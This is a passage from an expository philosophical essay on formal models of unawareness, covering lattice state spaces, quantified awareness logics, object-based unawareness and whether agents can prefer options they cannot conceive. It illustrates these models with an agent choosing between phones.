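The spaces form a *lattice*, meaning that any two have a smallest space that covers both vocabularies and a largest space that uses only what they share. Each state *projects* to a state in every poorer space by dropping whatever the poorer vocabulary cannot express. The state "p, not q" projects to "p" in the space for p, to "not q" in the space for q, and to the blank state in the empty space.

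Hal's awareness depends on which space contains the states he considers possible. Suppose the actual state is "p, q". Hal has never heard of z and does not know how the prices of x and y compare, so he considers the two states "p" and "not p" in the space for p possible. As before, he knows a sentence if it is true at every state he considers possible. The next table works this out for four sentences:

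| Sentence | States where it is true | Does Hal know it? |
|---|---|---|
| p | "p, q", "p, not q", "p" | No, because he considers "not p" possible |
| p or not p | All six states in the space for p and q and the space for p | Yes |
| q | "p, q", "not p, q", "q" | No, because it is not true at "p" or "not p" |
| q or not q | All six states in the space for p and q and the space for q | No, because neither "p" nor "not p" is among them |

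Hal knows that he does not know p. "Hal does not know p" is about p, so it has a truth value at the six states that mention p, and it is true at both states he considers possible. He does not know that he does not know q, because "Hal does not know q" is neither true nor false at those two states. So he is aware of p but unaware of q, and plausibility holds.

In a single state space, every state belongs to either a proposition or its negation. In the lattice, the sentence p is true at three of the nine states and false at three. It has no truth value at the other three ("q", "not q" and the blank state) because their vocabulary does not contain p. The negation of p therefore includes only the states where p is false, not those where p cannot be expressed.

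This is why the 1998 proof fails in this model. Hal never knows that he is unaware of q, so the sentence "Hal does not know that he is unaware of q" is true wherever it has a truth value. In an ordinary model, it would therefore be true at every state, and Hal would have to know it. Here it is true only at the six states whose descriptions include q, and the two states Hal considers possible are not among them. He can therefore fail to know it and still know every tautology about p.

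According to Schipper, Modica and Rustichini (1999) were the first economists to model unawareness, and their single-agent system looks in retrospect like part of such a lattice. Li (2009) reached a similar single-agent structure by starting with a set of yes-or-no questions and building the agent's state space from the ones the agent has in mind. An unpublished paper by Li (2008) extends this to several agents.

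With several agents, a lattice can also represent what one agent thinks another is unaware of. Schipper's example is a firm worth 100 dollars a share. Its owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower the value by 20 dollars, and a potential buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it by 20. Neither is aware of what the other has in mind. The owner considers possible only states in the space for the lawsuit, and in each of these the buyer considers possible only the blank state in the empty space. The owner therefore knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, but doesn't realize that the buyer is thinking about an innovation. These two spaces make up the owner's own model, which he could use without learning anything new. If he saw a full awareness model of the kind Fagin and Halpern devised, he would learn about the innovation.

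### Implicit knowledge in the lattice

An awareness model starts from implicit knowledge and derives explicit knowledge by adding awareness. The lattice model represents explicit knowledge directly, without needing implicit knowledge. But Halpern and Rêgo (2008) and Belardinelli and Rendsvig (2022) showed ways in which the two kinds of model are equivalent for explicit knowledge and awareness.

Belardinelli and Schipper (2024), in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, extended the equivalence to implicit knowledge. They define implicit knowledge in the lattice consistently with each agent's explicit knowledge, and also give a version of the lattice that starts from implicit knowledge and awareness. In the other direction, they construct a family of awareness models for different parts of the vocabulary, which can represent the agents' own views. Their results give a sound and complete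 logic for the lattice, with operators for implicit and explicit knowledge.

The equivalence does not show that Hal's explicit knowledge determines his implicit knowledge. Hal considers "p" and "not p" possible. If we extend this to the space for p and q by including every state that projects to either one, he considers all four states possible and has no implicit knowledge of z's battery. But the smaller set containing "p, q" and "not p, q" also projects to exactly "p" and "not p", and with this set he implicitly knows that z has a long battery life, as he did in the two-world model. Both sets fit everything he explicitly knows. Belardinelli and Schipper raise the same worry in an imagined conversation between an economist and a computer scientist, where the economist doubts that only one notion of implicit knowledge is consistent with explicit knowledge.

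The economist also asks what implicit knowledge is supposed to be. The computer scientist suggests that it is what the agent would know if she were aware of it. Schipper had already rejected this answer in his survey because becoming aware of something may also change the agent's information. He compares having implicit knowledge that is not explicit to Isaac Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity but not to be aware of it. The computer scientist replies that the notion is useful to engineers, who may know what information a distributed computer system contains even if no part of the system has worked it out yet. This is a good defence when someone has built the agent and can inspect it, but nobody built Hal, so it gives little reason to think he has a hidden view of z.

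### Replies that keep a single state space

Some authors accept the 1998 proof but deny that it rules out ordinary state spaces. In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) gives up standard necessitation, arguing that any agent with non-trivial unawareness violates it anyway, so necessitation cannot count against the ordinary model. Rathke proposes a revised version that is compatible with unawareness. Any such revision must also escape the second theorem of Dekel and colleagues, so if plausibility and both introspection conditions remain, it cannot require an agent who is aware of something to know the whole state space.

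In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2015) keep necessitation but drop the assumption that the conditions on unawareness hold at every state. They argue that the conditions need to hold only at states representing situations the modeller wants to describe. Other states are in the model only to represent what the agent fails to know. For example, a model of people who wrongly think each other irrational needs states where they are irrational, although the modeller does not predict that they will be.

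One of their models has four states. At each state, the agent groups some of the others together and is unaware of any event that would separate them:

| State | States she considers possible | States she groups together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 and 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 and 3 |

Only state 1 represents the situation of interest. Let E be the event that the actual state is 2. The agent is unaware of E at states 1, 3 and 4, because E would separate state 2 from others in its group. The event "she is unaware of E", which contains states 1, 3 and 4, also separates state 2 from states 3 and 4, so at state 1 she is unaware of being unaware of E. At state 1 she does not know that she is unaware of E, because she considers state 2 possible, and at state 2 she is aware of E. She also does not know that she lacks this knowledge, because she considers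 state 3 possible, and at state 3 she knows that she is unaware of E.

So all three conditions hold at state 1, but KU introspection fails at states 3 and 4. Fritz and Lederman argue that such failures are unavoidable. Plausibility and AU introspection together imply that the agent does not know that she does not know she is unaware of E. Models usually represent this by including a state she considers possible where she does know she is unaware of E.

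They also prove a new impossibility result that applies even if the conditions hold at only one state. Suppose an agent who is aware of an event is also aware of its negation, and an agent who is aware of a conjunction is aware of both parts. In a single state space, an agent who is aware of any event E is then aware of every event F:

1. E is the same set of states as "E and Ω", so she is aware of Ω.
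2. The negation of Ω is the empty event, so she is aware of that too.
3. The empty event is the same set of states as "the empty event and F", so she is aware of F.

Fritz and Lederman reject the principle that anyone aware of a conjunction is aware of each conjunct. In a single state space, "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" is the same event as "there is a sheep and there is no sheep", because neither is true at any state. Someone can conceive of this event by thinking about sheep, without having any concept of a black hole. This reply requires awareness to be a relation to events rather than to sentences, because it is hard to see how anyone could grasp the sentence "p and q" without grasping p.

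In return, the modeller can use ordinary probabilities and expected utilities. In another of Fritz and Lederman's examples, Alice and Bob start with the same probabilities for five equally likely states and can choose between two acts. One act has utilities of 1, 5, 7, 5 and 1 in the five states, and the other has a utility of 4 in each. At state 1, Alice considers only the first three states possible, so the variable act has an expected utility of (1 + 5 + 7) / 3, or about 4.3, and she chooses it. Bob considers all five states possible, so its expected utility for him is 3.8 and he chooses the constant act. The example shows that speculative trade, trade based purely on differences in information or awareness, can occur in a single state space. Robert Aumann's usual assumptions about knowledge rule out such trade.

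In *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, Elliott (2018) also keeps a single space of possible worlds but questions the conditions themselves. Elliott considers an agent unaware of a proposition if the agent lacks the concepts needed to entertain it. The condition that fails depends on whether K stands for belief or knowledge, and on what makes two thoughts have the same content.

If K stands for belief, Elliott gives up KU introspection, because people can have false beliefs about their own minds. For example, philosophers might convince a man called Iggy that nobody ever entertains a proposition. He would then believe he is unaware of a proposition he has just been thinking about.

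Knowledge has to be true, so this example does not carry over. One option is to give up AU introspection. On one theory of content, two thoughts have the same content if they are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Suppose an alien says, in its own language, that Iggy is unaware of the proposition that skirnobs, a fruit on its planet, are poisonous. Iggy does not understand the sentence, but he can think "what the alien said is true". If this thought has the same content as the alien's sentence, Iggy is aware of being unaware of the proposition about skirnobs.

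However, Elliott points out that Iggy could also think "the fruit the alien just mentioned is poisonous". By the same standard, he would then be aware of the original proposition. The example works only for someone with very few ways of describing things. On this theory, even Hal might count as aware of z if he can think of "the third phone that the shop will sell".

Elliott therefore considers a finer theory of content, on which two thoughts share a content only if someone could work out that they are equivalent without any evidence about the world. On this theory, Iggy's thought about what the alien said no longer has the same content as the alien's sentence, and AU introspection looks right again. If K stands for knowledge and the agent knows simple tautologies, the only condition the theorem leaves to give up is the part of plausibility that says an agent who is unaware of something does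 not know that she does not know it.

Hal's case shows how this part of plausibility can fail. By KU introspection, "Hal does not know that he is unaware of z" is true in every world. It then has the same content as "x will cost less than y, or it will not", which Hal knows. So he knows that he does not know he is unaware of z, although he can think this only as a triviality about x and y. In a single space of worlds, Hal can likewise know "z is better than x, or it is not" without being able to think of z or having any view about which phone is better.

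## Can an agent know that there is something it cannot conceive?

Hal cannot know that he is unaware of phone z, but he may well know that there are phones he has never heard of. *Awareness of unawareness* is an agent's recognition that there is something she cannot conceive, even though she cannot say what it is. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a family doctor who sends a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of things that could help the patient and that she is unaware of them herself, but she is unlikely to know what they are.

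KU introspection rules out the first kind of knowledge because such knowledge would be self-defeating. Let q be "z has a long battery life". To know explicitly that he is unaware of q, Hal would have to be aware of the sentence "Hal is unaware of q", and so of q itself. The sentence "there is something I am unaware of" doesn't raise this problem, because it contains no atomic proposition that Hal would have to be aware of.

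Fagin and Halpern's logic cannot express "there is something I am unaware of". Its formulas combine atomic propositions with "not", "and" and the operators for knowledge and awareness, so every claim about unawareness has to name what the agent is unaware of. Listing many candidates would not help, because to know "I am unaware of q, or of r, or of s", Hal would have to be aware of all three.

### Quantifying over formulas

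Halpern and Rêgo add variables that stand for formulas. If ∃v means "there is a formula v such that" and ¬ means "not", the missing sentence is:

K(∃v ¬A(v))

The agent explicitly knows that there is a formula she is unaware of. The order of the symbols matters because ∃v K(¬A(v)) would mean that there is a particular formula she knows she is unaware of, which is impossible.

The formula ∃v ¬A(v) is true at a world if at least one formula lies outside the agent's awareness set there. Halpern and Rêgo let v stand only for formulas without quantifiers. Otherwise "every formula is true" would be one of the formulas it describes, so its truth would depend on itself.

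Their example has an investor, a broker and a single world, which both men consider possible. Two atomic propositions are true there: the NASDAQ index is more likely to rise than to fall tomorrow, and Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings. With only one world, both men implicitly know every truth, so each explicitly knows exactly the truths in his own awareness set:

| True sentence | Does the investor explicitly know it? | Does the broker explicitly know it? |
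|---|---|---|
| The NASDAQ is more likely to rise than to fall | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings | No | Yes |
| The broker is aware of the Amazon news and the investor is not | No | Yes |
| The broker is aware of something that the investor is not | Yes | No |

The investor knows that he is missing something but not what it is. The broker's last answer is odd because he knows what the investor is missing but not that the investor is missing something. Halpern and Rêgo suggest requiring that an agent who is aware of a particular case also be aware of the general statement. This requirement is met if atomic propositions generate awareness, because the general statement contains no atomic propositions.

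However, every agent is then aware of the sentence "there is something I am unaware of", and Halpern and Rêgo consider this unreasonable in many applications. They also propose a weaker condition, but it makes a difference only for an agent who is aware of no atomic propositions.

Quantifiers also make the logic harder to compute with. Halpern and Rêgo give sound and complete axioms, so a program could list the valid formulas one by one, but they prove that no algorithm can decide for every formula whether it is valid.

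### Being unsure whether anything is missing

Adding quantifiers changes the earlier two-world model of Hal. His awareness set leaves out every formula about z at both worlds, so "there is something Hal is unaware of" is true at both. He is aware of this sentence because it contains no atomic propositions, so he explicitly knows it. But nothing in his story suggests he suspects he is missing a phone.

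An agent in this logic who knows what she is aware of cannot be unsure whether she is aware of everything. The economists Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung give a short proof in the *Journal of Mechanism and Institution Design* (2022). An unsure agent considers two kinds of world possible, one where no formula lies outside her awareness set and one where some formula does. That formula belongs to her awareness set at the first world but not at the second. But an agent who knows what she is aware of has the same awareness set at every world she considers possible.

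*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) solves the problem by giving each world its own vocabulary. A sentence has a truth value at a world only if that world's vocabulary contains all the atomic propositions in the sentence, and "every formula" means every formula in that vocabulary. An agent's awareness set can then stay the same across worlds while the number of formulas outside it varies.

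Let p be "x will cost less than y". Hal is aware of exactly the formulas that need no atomic proposition except p. World 1 has only p in its vocabulary, world 2 has p and q, and world 3 has p and another unfamiliar proposition, r. Hal is aware of everything at world 1 but not at worlds 2 and 3. If the actual world is world 2, his view of his own awareness depends on which worlds he considers possible:

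| Worlds Hal considers possible | His view |
|---|---|
| World 1 | He believes that he is aware of everything |
| Worlds 1 and 2 | He is unsure whether he is aware of everything |
| Worlds 2 and 3 | He knows that there is something he is unaware of |

In the first row, Hal has *naive unawareness*, meaning he does not suspect that he is missing anything. He is wrong about this, so the row describes belief rather than knowledge. Board and Chung call this attitude "living in denial". They use "living in paranoia" for believing, rightly or wrongly, that there is something one is unaware of.

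The second row shows why the new logic needs different axioms. If world 1 were the actual world, Hal would know of each formula in that world's vocabulary that he is aware of it. But he would not know that he is aware of every formula, because for all he knows there are others.

Hal considers some worlds possible even though he lacks their vocabulary. Halpern and Rêgo treat q and r as mere labels for things he cannot conceive, and they prove that swapping two such labels makes no difference to what he knows. The number of labels matters, since Hal might wonder whether he has missed one phone or two. Halpern and Piermont's *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) adds that a world's vocabulary may have to include propositions nobody is aware of. An early industrialist could then know that burning coal has some effect that no one has yet conceived.

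Halpern and Rêgo also suggest that an agent should not use the same label at every world he considers possible, which is why the last row of the table needs world 3. If Hal considered only world 2 possible, q would be part of every world he considers possible even though he is unaware of it. Under their condition, he is aware of exactly the formulas that have a truth value at all the worlds he considers possible, so the modeller no longer needs a separate awareness set. Without quantifiers, the logic of implicit knowledge also has the same axioms as the lattice model of Heifetz and colleagues.

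This also means that Hal has no implicit knowledge that he cannot express. Anything he implicitly knows must have a truth value at every world he considers possible, so he is aware of it and knows it explicitly. In the earlier two-world model, by contrast, he implicitly knew that z has a long battery life but could not express it.

An agent can still have indirect information about what he cannot conceive. For example, he may know that the shopkeeper knows some truth that he himself cannot conceive. Halpern and Rêgo note that an agent may collect enough of this information to describe the thing and talk about it. People then usually invent a name for it and add the name to their language, a step that Halpern and Rêgo's logic does not cover.

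### Formulas or objects?

Board and Chung (2007) found the same solution independently, but in their models agents are unaware of objects rather than formulas. *Object-Based Unawareness* starts from a logic that describes objects and their properties. Each state has a set of objects that exist there, and "everything" means everything in that set. If Hal is aware of x and y, he can be unsure whether other phones exist because he considers two states possible, one where only x and y exist and one where z exists too.

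They wanted a firmer basis for models that economists were already using. In one, a buyer and a seller negotiate a contract knowing there may be a better design that neither has thought of. In another, an American founding father drafts a Bill of Rights that a judge will interpret 200 years later. He is aware of some rights and unsure whether there are others.

In Board and Chung's models, an event is a set of states paired with the set of objects that its description mentions. Hal is aware of an event if he is aware of every object it mentions. He is therefore aware of the earlier tautology about the prices of x and y but not of the one about z's battery, although both hold in the same states. With events defined this way, economists can keep working with sets of states, and the theorem of Dekel and colleagues does not apply. Board and Chung (2021), in *Object-based unawareness: Axioms*,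 verify that their agents satisfy the introspection conditions. KU introspection rules out only knowing that one is unaware of a specific event, so an agent can still know that there is something it is unaware of.

A logic that quantifies over objects lets an agent express more precise suspicions. Hal can wonder whether there is a phone he has never heard of that has a longer battery life than x. He cannot express this in Halpern and Rêgo's logic, because its atomic propositions have no parts. In that logic, he can only wonder whether there is a formula he is unaware of, or one that someone else knows to be true.

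On the other hand, Board and Chung's agents are aware of every property, since their awareness depends only on objects. Their model fits Hal's case if z is an ordinary phone, but it fits the early industrialists less well because they lacked the concept of a greenhouse effect. A modeller could treat that concept as an object, much as Board and Chung treat rights, but Halpern and Rêgo's logic can represent the missing concept directly.

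A modeller who uses objects must also decide what an agent believes about properties that no familiar object has. Suppose neither x nor y has a folding screen. Hal is aware of the sentence "no phone has a folding screen", since it mentions no particular phone. Board, Chung and Schipper (2009), in *Two models of unawareness*, describe three possibilities for such cases: he might leave the question open, believe that no phone has one, or believe that some phone does. They see no reason to prefer any of these without a specific context.

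They also show that every lattice model of the kind Heifetz and colleagues devised has an equivalent object-based model, and that the reverse holds under certain restrictions. For this comparison they assume that the same objects exist in every state, so it does not cover agents who are unsure whether they are aware of everything.

### Can a rational agent know whether she knows everything?

Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, argues that a rational agent cannot know whether she knows everything. This seems to conflict with the quantified logics. Like the theorem of Dekel and colleagues, the argument uses a single set of states Ω and a knowledge operator K. Rathke assumes only monotonicity and truth, which means that K(E) ⊆ E for every event E. Necessitation is not among the assumptions, so there may be states where the agent does not know Ω. Rathke takes ¬K(Ω), the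 set of these states, to represent her lack of knowledge of some event, and proves that she can never know it:

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| K(¬K(Ω)) ⊆ ¬K(Ω) | Truth |
| K(¬K(Ω)) ⊆ K(Ω) | Monotonicity, because ¬K(Ω) ⊆ Ω |
| K(¬K(Ω)) = ∅ | No state belongs to both K(Ω) and ¬K(Ω) |

The proof is valid, but ¬K(Ω) is the event that the agent knows nothing, not the event that there is something she does not know. This follows from monotonicity, as in the discussion of Dekel and colleagues' theorem. Rathke derives it too, but still interprets ¬K(Ω) as a gap in the agent's knowledge. The theorem shows that nobody can know that she knows nothing, which is unsurprising, because she would then know something.

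On a more natural definition, an agent knows everything if she knows every event that is true in the actual state. She can then know that she does not know everything. Suppose there are two states, one where x will cost less than y and one where it will not, and Hal cannot tell them apart. In both states he knows Ω, the event that contains both, but neither of the events that contain just one state, so truth and monotonicity hold. Each state therefore has a true event he does not know. "Hal does not know everything" is true in both states, so he knows it. If he could tell the states apart, he would know every true event in both, and he would know that he knows everything.

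Even on Rathke's interpretation of ¬K(Ω), the theorem supports only half of the conclusion. An agent who cannot know whether something is true can know neither that it is true nor that it is false. Rathke proves that an agent never knows ¬K(Ω), but she may still know K(Ω). In both versions of the two-state example, Hal knows Ω in every state, and he knows that he knows it.

Rathke adds that learning does not remove the limitation. An agent who learns a new event can know that she did not know everything before, but she cannot know whether she knows everything now. The formal example again concerns total ignorance, because it assumes that she previously did not know Ω wherever the new event is true. It does not cover Hal learning that x will cost less than y, since he knew Ω all along.

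The theorem therefore does not conflict with the quantified logics. When Hal knows that there is a phone he has never heard of, he knows something, so he is not in the condition that Rathke proves unknowable. In those logics, an agent can even know that she is aware of everything, provided that no world she considers possible has a vocabulary larger than her own, but they include no account of how she could find this out. The family doctor knows that specialists have training she lacks, which is good evidence that she is missing something, but it is hard to see what evidence could show her that she is aware of everything.

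## Can an agent have, or lack, a preference over an option it cannot conceive?

Awareness logic can represent what Hal knows about phone z and whether he suspects there is a phone he is unaware of, but it does not settle whether he already prefers z to x, or x to z. He might have no attitude to z at all, or he might have a ranking of z that he cannot access. He might also count as preferring z if he would prefer it once he heard of it, or he might prefer it only under a description such as "something better than x and y".

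### No attitude at all

The simplest view is that an agent has preferences only over the options she is aware of. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2013) formalizes this view. The agent has a preference relation over the acts she can currently conceive, and when she discovers something new, a relation over a larger set of acts replaces it. An axiom called invariant risk preferences requires her ranking of lotteries to stay the same whichever set of acts is under consideration. For example, if Hal prefers x for certain to a coin toss between x and y, he should still prefer it after hearing of z. But his old relation covers only options built from x and y, so it does not rank z.

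Richard Bradley holds a similar view about attitudes in general. According to Mahtani, he claims that an agent can form attitudes only towards propositions she is aware of. In his reply to her criticisms, Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, distinguishes four layers:

| Layer | Bradley's example |
|---|---|
| Prospects the agent is attending to | What rationality requires, while he is writing about it |
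| Prospects she has an attitude to but is not attending to | Whether there is milk in his fridge |
| Prospects she is aware of but has formed no attitude to | Whether most residents of Kathmandu keep milk in their fridges |
| Prospects she is strictly unaware of | For an ancient Egyptian, which of today's smartphones has the longest battery life |

Bradley could form an opinion about Kathmandu with a little effort, but the Egyptian lacked the concepts he would need to form one about smartphones.

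The best argument for this view is that preferences are for guiding choice. On Bradley's account, an agent should choose the option she most prefers among the alternatives she believes are real options for her. Phone z is not one of those alternatives for Hal, so a preference for it could not guide his choice today, and he would not be irrational for failing to act on it.

Indifference is a definite opinion about how two options compare, so Hal's lack of attitude toward z is not indifference. Suppose he prefers x to y. If he were indifferent between z and x, and also between z and y, he would have to be indifferent between x and y, which contradicts his preference. So he cannot be indifferent between z and everything else. He would have to rank z in a particular place, such as level with x or level with y, but nothing in his mind determines where.

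Incomparability does not have this problem, since z could be incomparable with both phones. But incomparability requires Hal to have considered z, and he has not. If the absence of a ranking were enough, he would also find x incomparable with every phone anyone will build in the next century. Incomparability can also guide what he does. When he cannot weigh x's camera against y's privacy, he can ask a friend for advice or keep both phones on his shortlist, but he can do neither with z.

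The one-dollar test cannot show whether Hal is indifferent between the phones or finds them incomparable, because offering him z would make him aware of it. Any response he gives would reflect the larger ranking he forms after hearing of z. Piermont contrasts this with asking someone to rank risky prospects, which does not seem to change their attitude to risk.

The no-attitude view has more trouble explaining how people react when they learn of a new option. Imagine two customers who have heard only of x and y and rank them the same way. A shop assistant tells them both about z, which has a very long battery life. One wants it at once and the other is not interested. They must have differed beforehand in some way that bears on z, and a theory that leaves z out of their preferences seems to omit that difference.

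Bradley can answer that the customers differed in their attitudes to properties. He explains his desire for a particular pear by his preference for sweet fruit and his belief that this pear is sweet. Similarly, one customer may have been aware of battery life and cared about it all along. That attitude leads her to prefer z only when she learns that z has good battery life.

This explains her reaction without giving her an earlier preference for z. Bradley points out that liking one property does not settle how someone ranks a whole option. The sweet pear may also be discoloured, and he may dislike that. The explanation also depends on z having properties that the customers already understand. If z's main attraction is something they have no concept of, their earlier attitudes to battery life and cameras may explain very little.

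### An implicit preference

Piermont's model gives Hal a ranking of z from the beginning. Each state has a utility function that assigns a number to every object, including objects Hal has never heard of. The model also specifies which states he considers possible and which objects he is aware of. It defines three preference relations from these parts:

- Hal *truly* prefers one phone to another at a state if its utility is higher there.
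- He *implicitly* prefers it if its utility is higher at every state he considers possible.
- He *explicitly* prefers it if he implicitly prefers it and is aware of both phones.

Piermont states the definitions for "at least as good as", but they work in the same way. His example has two states, and Hal cannot tell which is actual:

| | Utility of x | Utility of y | Utility of z |
|---|---|---|---|
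| State 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At state 1 Hal is aware only of x and y. His three rankings there come apart:

| Ranking | True preference? | Implicit preference? | Explicit preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x above y | Yes | No, because state 2 reverses it | No |
| z above x | Yes | Yes | No, because he is unaware of z |
| z above y | Yes | Yes | No, because he is unaware of z |

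At state 2 Hal is aware of all three phones, so his explicit preferences match his implicit ones. He ranks z first but still cannot order x and y.

In the example, Hal has no explicit preference between x and y because he does not know which state is actual, and none between x and z because he is unaware of z. Piermont notes that assigning probabilities to the states lets Hal compare x and y. If he thinks the two states equally likely, x and y both have an expected utility of 0.5 and he is indifferent between them. If he gives state 1 a probability of 0.7, x has an expected utility of 0.7 and y has 0.3, so he prefers x. But he can make this calculation only for phones he is aware of, so no probabilities for the two states would let him compare x with z.

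If Hal has an implicit ranking, it makes sense to think that he is missing out. Suppose the actual state is state 1 and he buys x. When he hears about z the next day, he may feel that he had wanted it all along without knowing it. On Piermont's model he is right, since he bought x, with a utility of 1, when he could have had z, with a utility of 2. On the no-attitude view, x was the best purchase by his own standards at the time, and he formed a new ranking only afterward.

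However, the model does not explain what makes it true that z has a utility of 2 for Hal. If the modeller changed that utility to −1 at both states, Hal would implicitly rank z last, but he would rank x and y as before. More generally, Piermont proves that any transitive ranking in which each option is at least as good as itself could belong to an agent who is aware of everything or to one who is unaware of further options. Piermont also proves that a refusal to commit to any plan can reveal unawareness, but such a refusal does not show where z ranks.

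In the earlier two-world model, the modeller also stipulated that z has a long battery life, but that is a fact about the phone and does not depend on Hal. His preference for z has to depend on him in some way, and it is hard to find a fact about him that would make it true that he prefers z.

His attitudes to properties might determine the number if z only combines familiar features in a new way and he already knows how to trade them off, but they cannot if z has a feature he has no concept of. The number could instead measure how good z would be for him, but the utility function would then measure his welfare rather than his preferences, since a phone can be good for someone who does not want it.

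Piermont does not need to settle the question, because he introduces implicit preference only for comparison with explicit preference, and for that comparison the modeller can stipulate the utility of z. He assumes that only explicit preferences can be meaningfully observed, since an agent can act only on what she explicitly knows. The utility of z is a claim about Hal's mind only if something about Hal supports it. Piermont describes implicit knowledge as what the agent would know if she were fully aware and logically omniscient, and the utility of z might similarly reflect what Hal would prefer if he were aware of z.

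### What Hal would prefer on hearing of z

Mahtani defends this kind of account for belief. Someone who knows the answer to a quiz question but cannot recall it will recognise it when she hears it. A person in denial may come to admit something without gaining new evidence. In both cases, the person's dispositions reveal the attitude. The attitude causes these dispositions on some theories and consists of them on others.

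Her main argument concerns surprise. Two people may never have thought of a possibility, such as an extra tenant in a friend's flat, yet one is mildly surprised to learn that it is true while the other is astonished. If neither had any attitude to it beforehand, the difference would have no psychological explanation. Mahtani concludes that they had different attitudes to it all along. These might be degrees of belief, understood as dispositions to bet, or attitudes of some other sort.

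The *dispositional thesis* extends this from belief to preference. Hal now prefers z to x if he would prefer z to x once he became aware of z. The thesis explains why the two customers in the shop reacted differently. It also supplies a fact about Hal that could determine the utility of z in Piermont's model.

Bradley objects that a disposition may have nothing to do with an agent's reasons. He imagines that he has never heard of quetzals, a kind of bird, but is disposed to accept even bets on any claim about unfamiliar things whose names begin with "q". He would then accept an even bet that quetzals can fly. In his view, this does not mean that he already has a corresponding degree of belief, or that he should adopt one when he learns that quetzals exist. Betting dispositions are good evidence of belief only when the person can rationally assess what the bet is worth.

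The disposition in Bradley's example also depends on the name. If someone described the bird to him without using the word "quetzal", he might bet differently. Preferences can depend on descriptions in the same way. Suppose that z runs for three days on one charge but takes all night to charge. Hal would prefer z to x if one shop assistant introduced it by its battery life, but he would prefer x if another introduced z by its charging time. Both descriptions are true. The dispositional thesis then implies that Hal, before he enters the shop, prefers z to x and also prefers x to z.

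A defender of the thesis has to say which introduction counts. One choice is to tell Hal only that there is a third phone called z. Bradley recommends starting with cases like this, where awareness grows without new information, and gives the example of learning just before a race that an unknown third horse is running. But if Hal learns nothing about z except its name, he will probably have no preference between z and x, so according to the thesis he has none now.

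The defender could instead require that Hal learn everything relevant about all three phones. The order in which he hears the facts may then matter less. But people often don't want now what they would want if they were fully informed. A diner who orders the fish without knowing that it has spoiled does not prefer the soup, though she would if she knew.

It seems better to require that Hal would form the same preference after any fair introduction to z. If z is identical to x but costs half as much, almost any honest description will lead him to prefer it. If z has both advantages and drawbacks, different descriptions may lead him to different rankings, in which case there is no fact about which phone he prefers. This version avoids the contradiction, but it requires an account of what makes an introduction fair.

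Even a stable disposition may be a disposition to acquire a preference rather than a sign that the agent already has one. Someone who has never drunk coffee might come to love it after a month, no matter who introduced her to it, but it would be odd to say that she loves it now. Learning a radically new concept may work the same way, because it can change what a person cares about. Mahtani sets aside such concepts and transformative experiences, so her argument gives the least support where the option is inconceivable in the strongest sense.

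Steele and Stefánsson also connect present preferences with those of a more aware self, but more cautiously. They argue that if an agent expects to change only by becoming more aware, she should not expect to rank two actions differently afterwards. For example, she should not prefer the beach to staying at home if she expects to reverse this preference once she can name the kinds of weather she has not thought of. The principle does not cover transformative experiences or anything else that would disturb her reasoning, and it applies only to pairs of actions she can already consider. It can therefore constrain how Hal ranks x and y, but it cannot give him a preference for z.

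The dispositional thesis is most plausible for options that an agent has forgotten or never happened to consider. A disposition to rank a forgotten phone first comes from an earlier judgement, but if Hal has no concept of what z does, his disposition to rank it may depend mostly on how he would acquire that concept.

### Preferring something under a description

Hal can also have a view about z without being able to think of z in particular. As Piermont puts it, he may imagine a world in which he prefers something to x and y, although he cannot know that this something is z. Two formulas with the symbols in a different order separate these thoughts, where a ≻ b means that a is preferred to b:

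- K(∃a (a ≻ x and a ≻ y)): Hal explicitly knows that there is something he prefers to x and y.
- ∃a K(a ≻ x and a ≻ y): there is a particular thing that Hal explicitly knows he prefers to x and y.

At state 1 in Piermont's two-state example, the first formula is true and the second is false. Phone z has the highest utility at both states, so "something is better than x and y" is true at both. Hal explicitly knows this sentence because it names only x and y, which he is aware of, but he has no explicit knowledge about z.

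Such descriptions can carry much more information. In *Partial Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2018) consider a person who wants a new computer and has read a magazine article about quantum computers. She knows that they can factor whole numbers faster than ordinary computers, but she has never heard of the qubit states they depend on. Her partial knowledge may well let her think about what a quantum computer would be worth to her, which she could not do if she had never heard of them.

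Their logic has *objects*, *properties* that objects may have, and *concepts*, which combine properties using "and", "or" and "not". An agent is *partially aware* of a concept if she is aware of the concept but not of all the properties that define it. In the example, a quantum computer is a computer with a further property, QP. The buyer is aware of the concept "quantum computer" and the property "computer" but not of QP. She can still know that some property distinguishes quantum computers from other computers, and that anything with this property also has one she understands, such as speed at factoring.

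Halpern and Piermont then ask what the utility of an object may depend on when an agent is unaware of some of its properties. They compare three principles, which they call A1, A2 and A3. Each one requires the agent to value two objects equally if they match in certain respects:

| Principle | The objects have the same value if they share | May she prefer a stock because of a property she is unaware of? | May she value a quantum computer more without knowing any property that distinguishes it? |
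|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | All their properties | Yes | Yes |
| A2 | All the properties and concepts she is aware of | No | Yes |
| A3 | All the properties she is aware of | No | No |

The stock example shows why A1 may be reasonable. An investor sees other people buying one stock and not another. She cannot say what makes the first one better, but she assumes it has some good property the other lacks. In the model, she considers it possible that the first stock has a property outside her vocabulary and that this property raises a stock's utility. Halpern and Piermont suggest that similar reasoning helps explain the high valuation of some cryptocurrencies.

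Under A1, the investor cannot value a stock because somebody else values it, even if she plans to sell it to that person. Other buyers matter only because their behaviour is evidence that the stock has a good property. The example also depends on her vocabulary. If it includes the property "other people like it", she is aware of a difference between the stocks, and A2 and A3 also allow her to value them differently.

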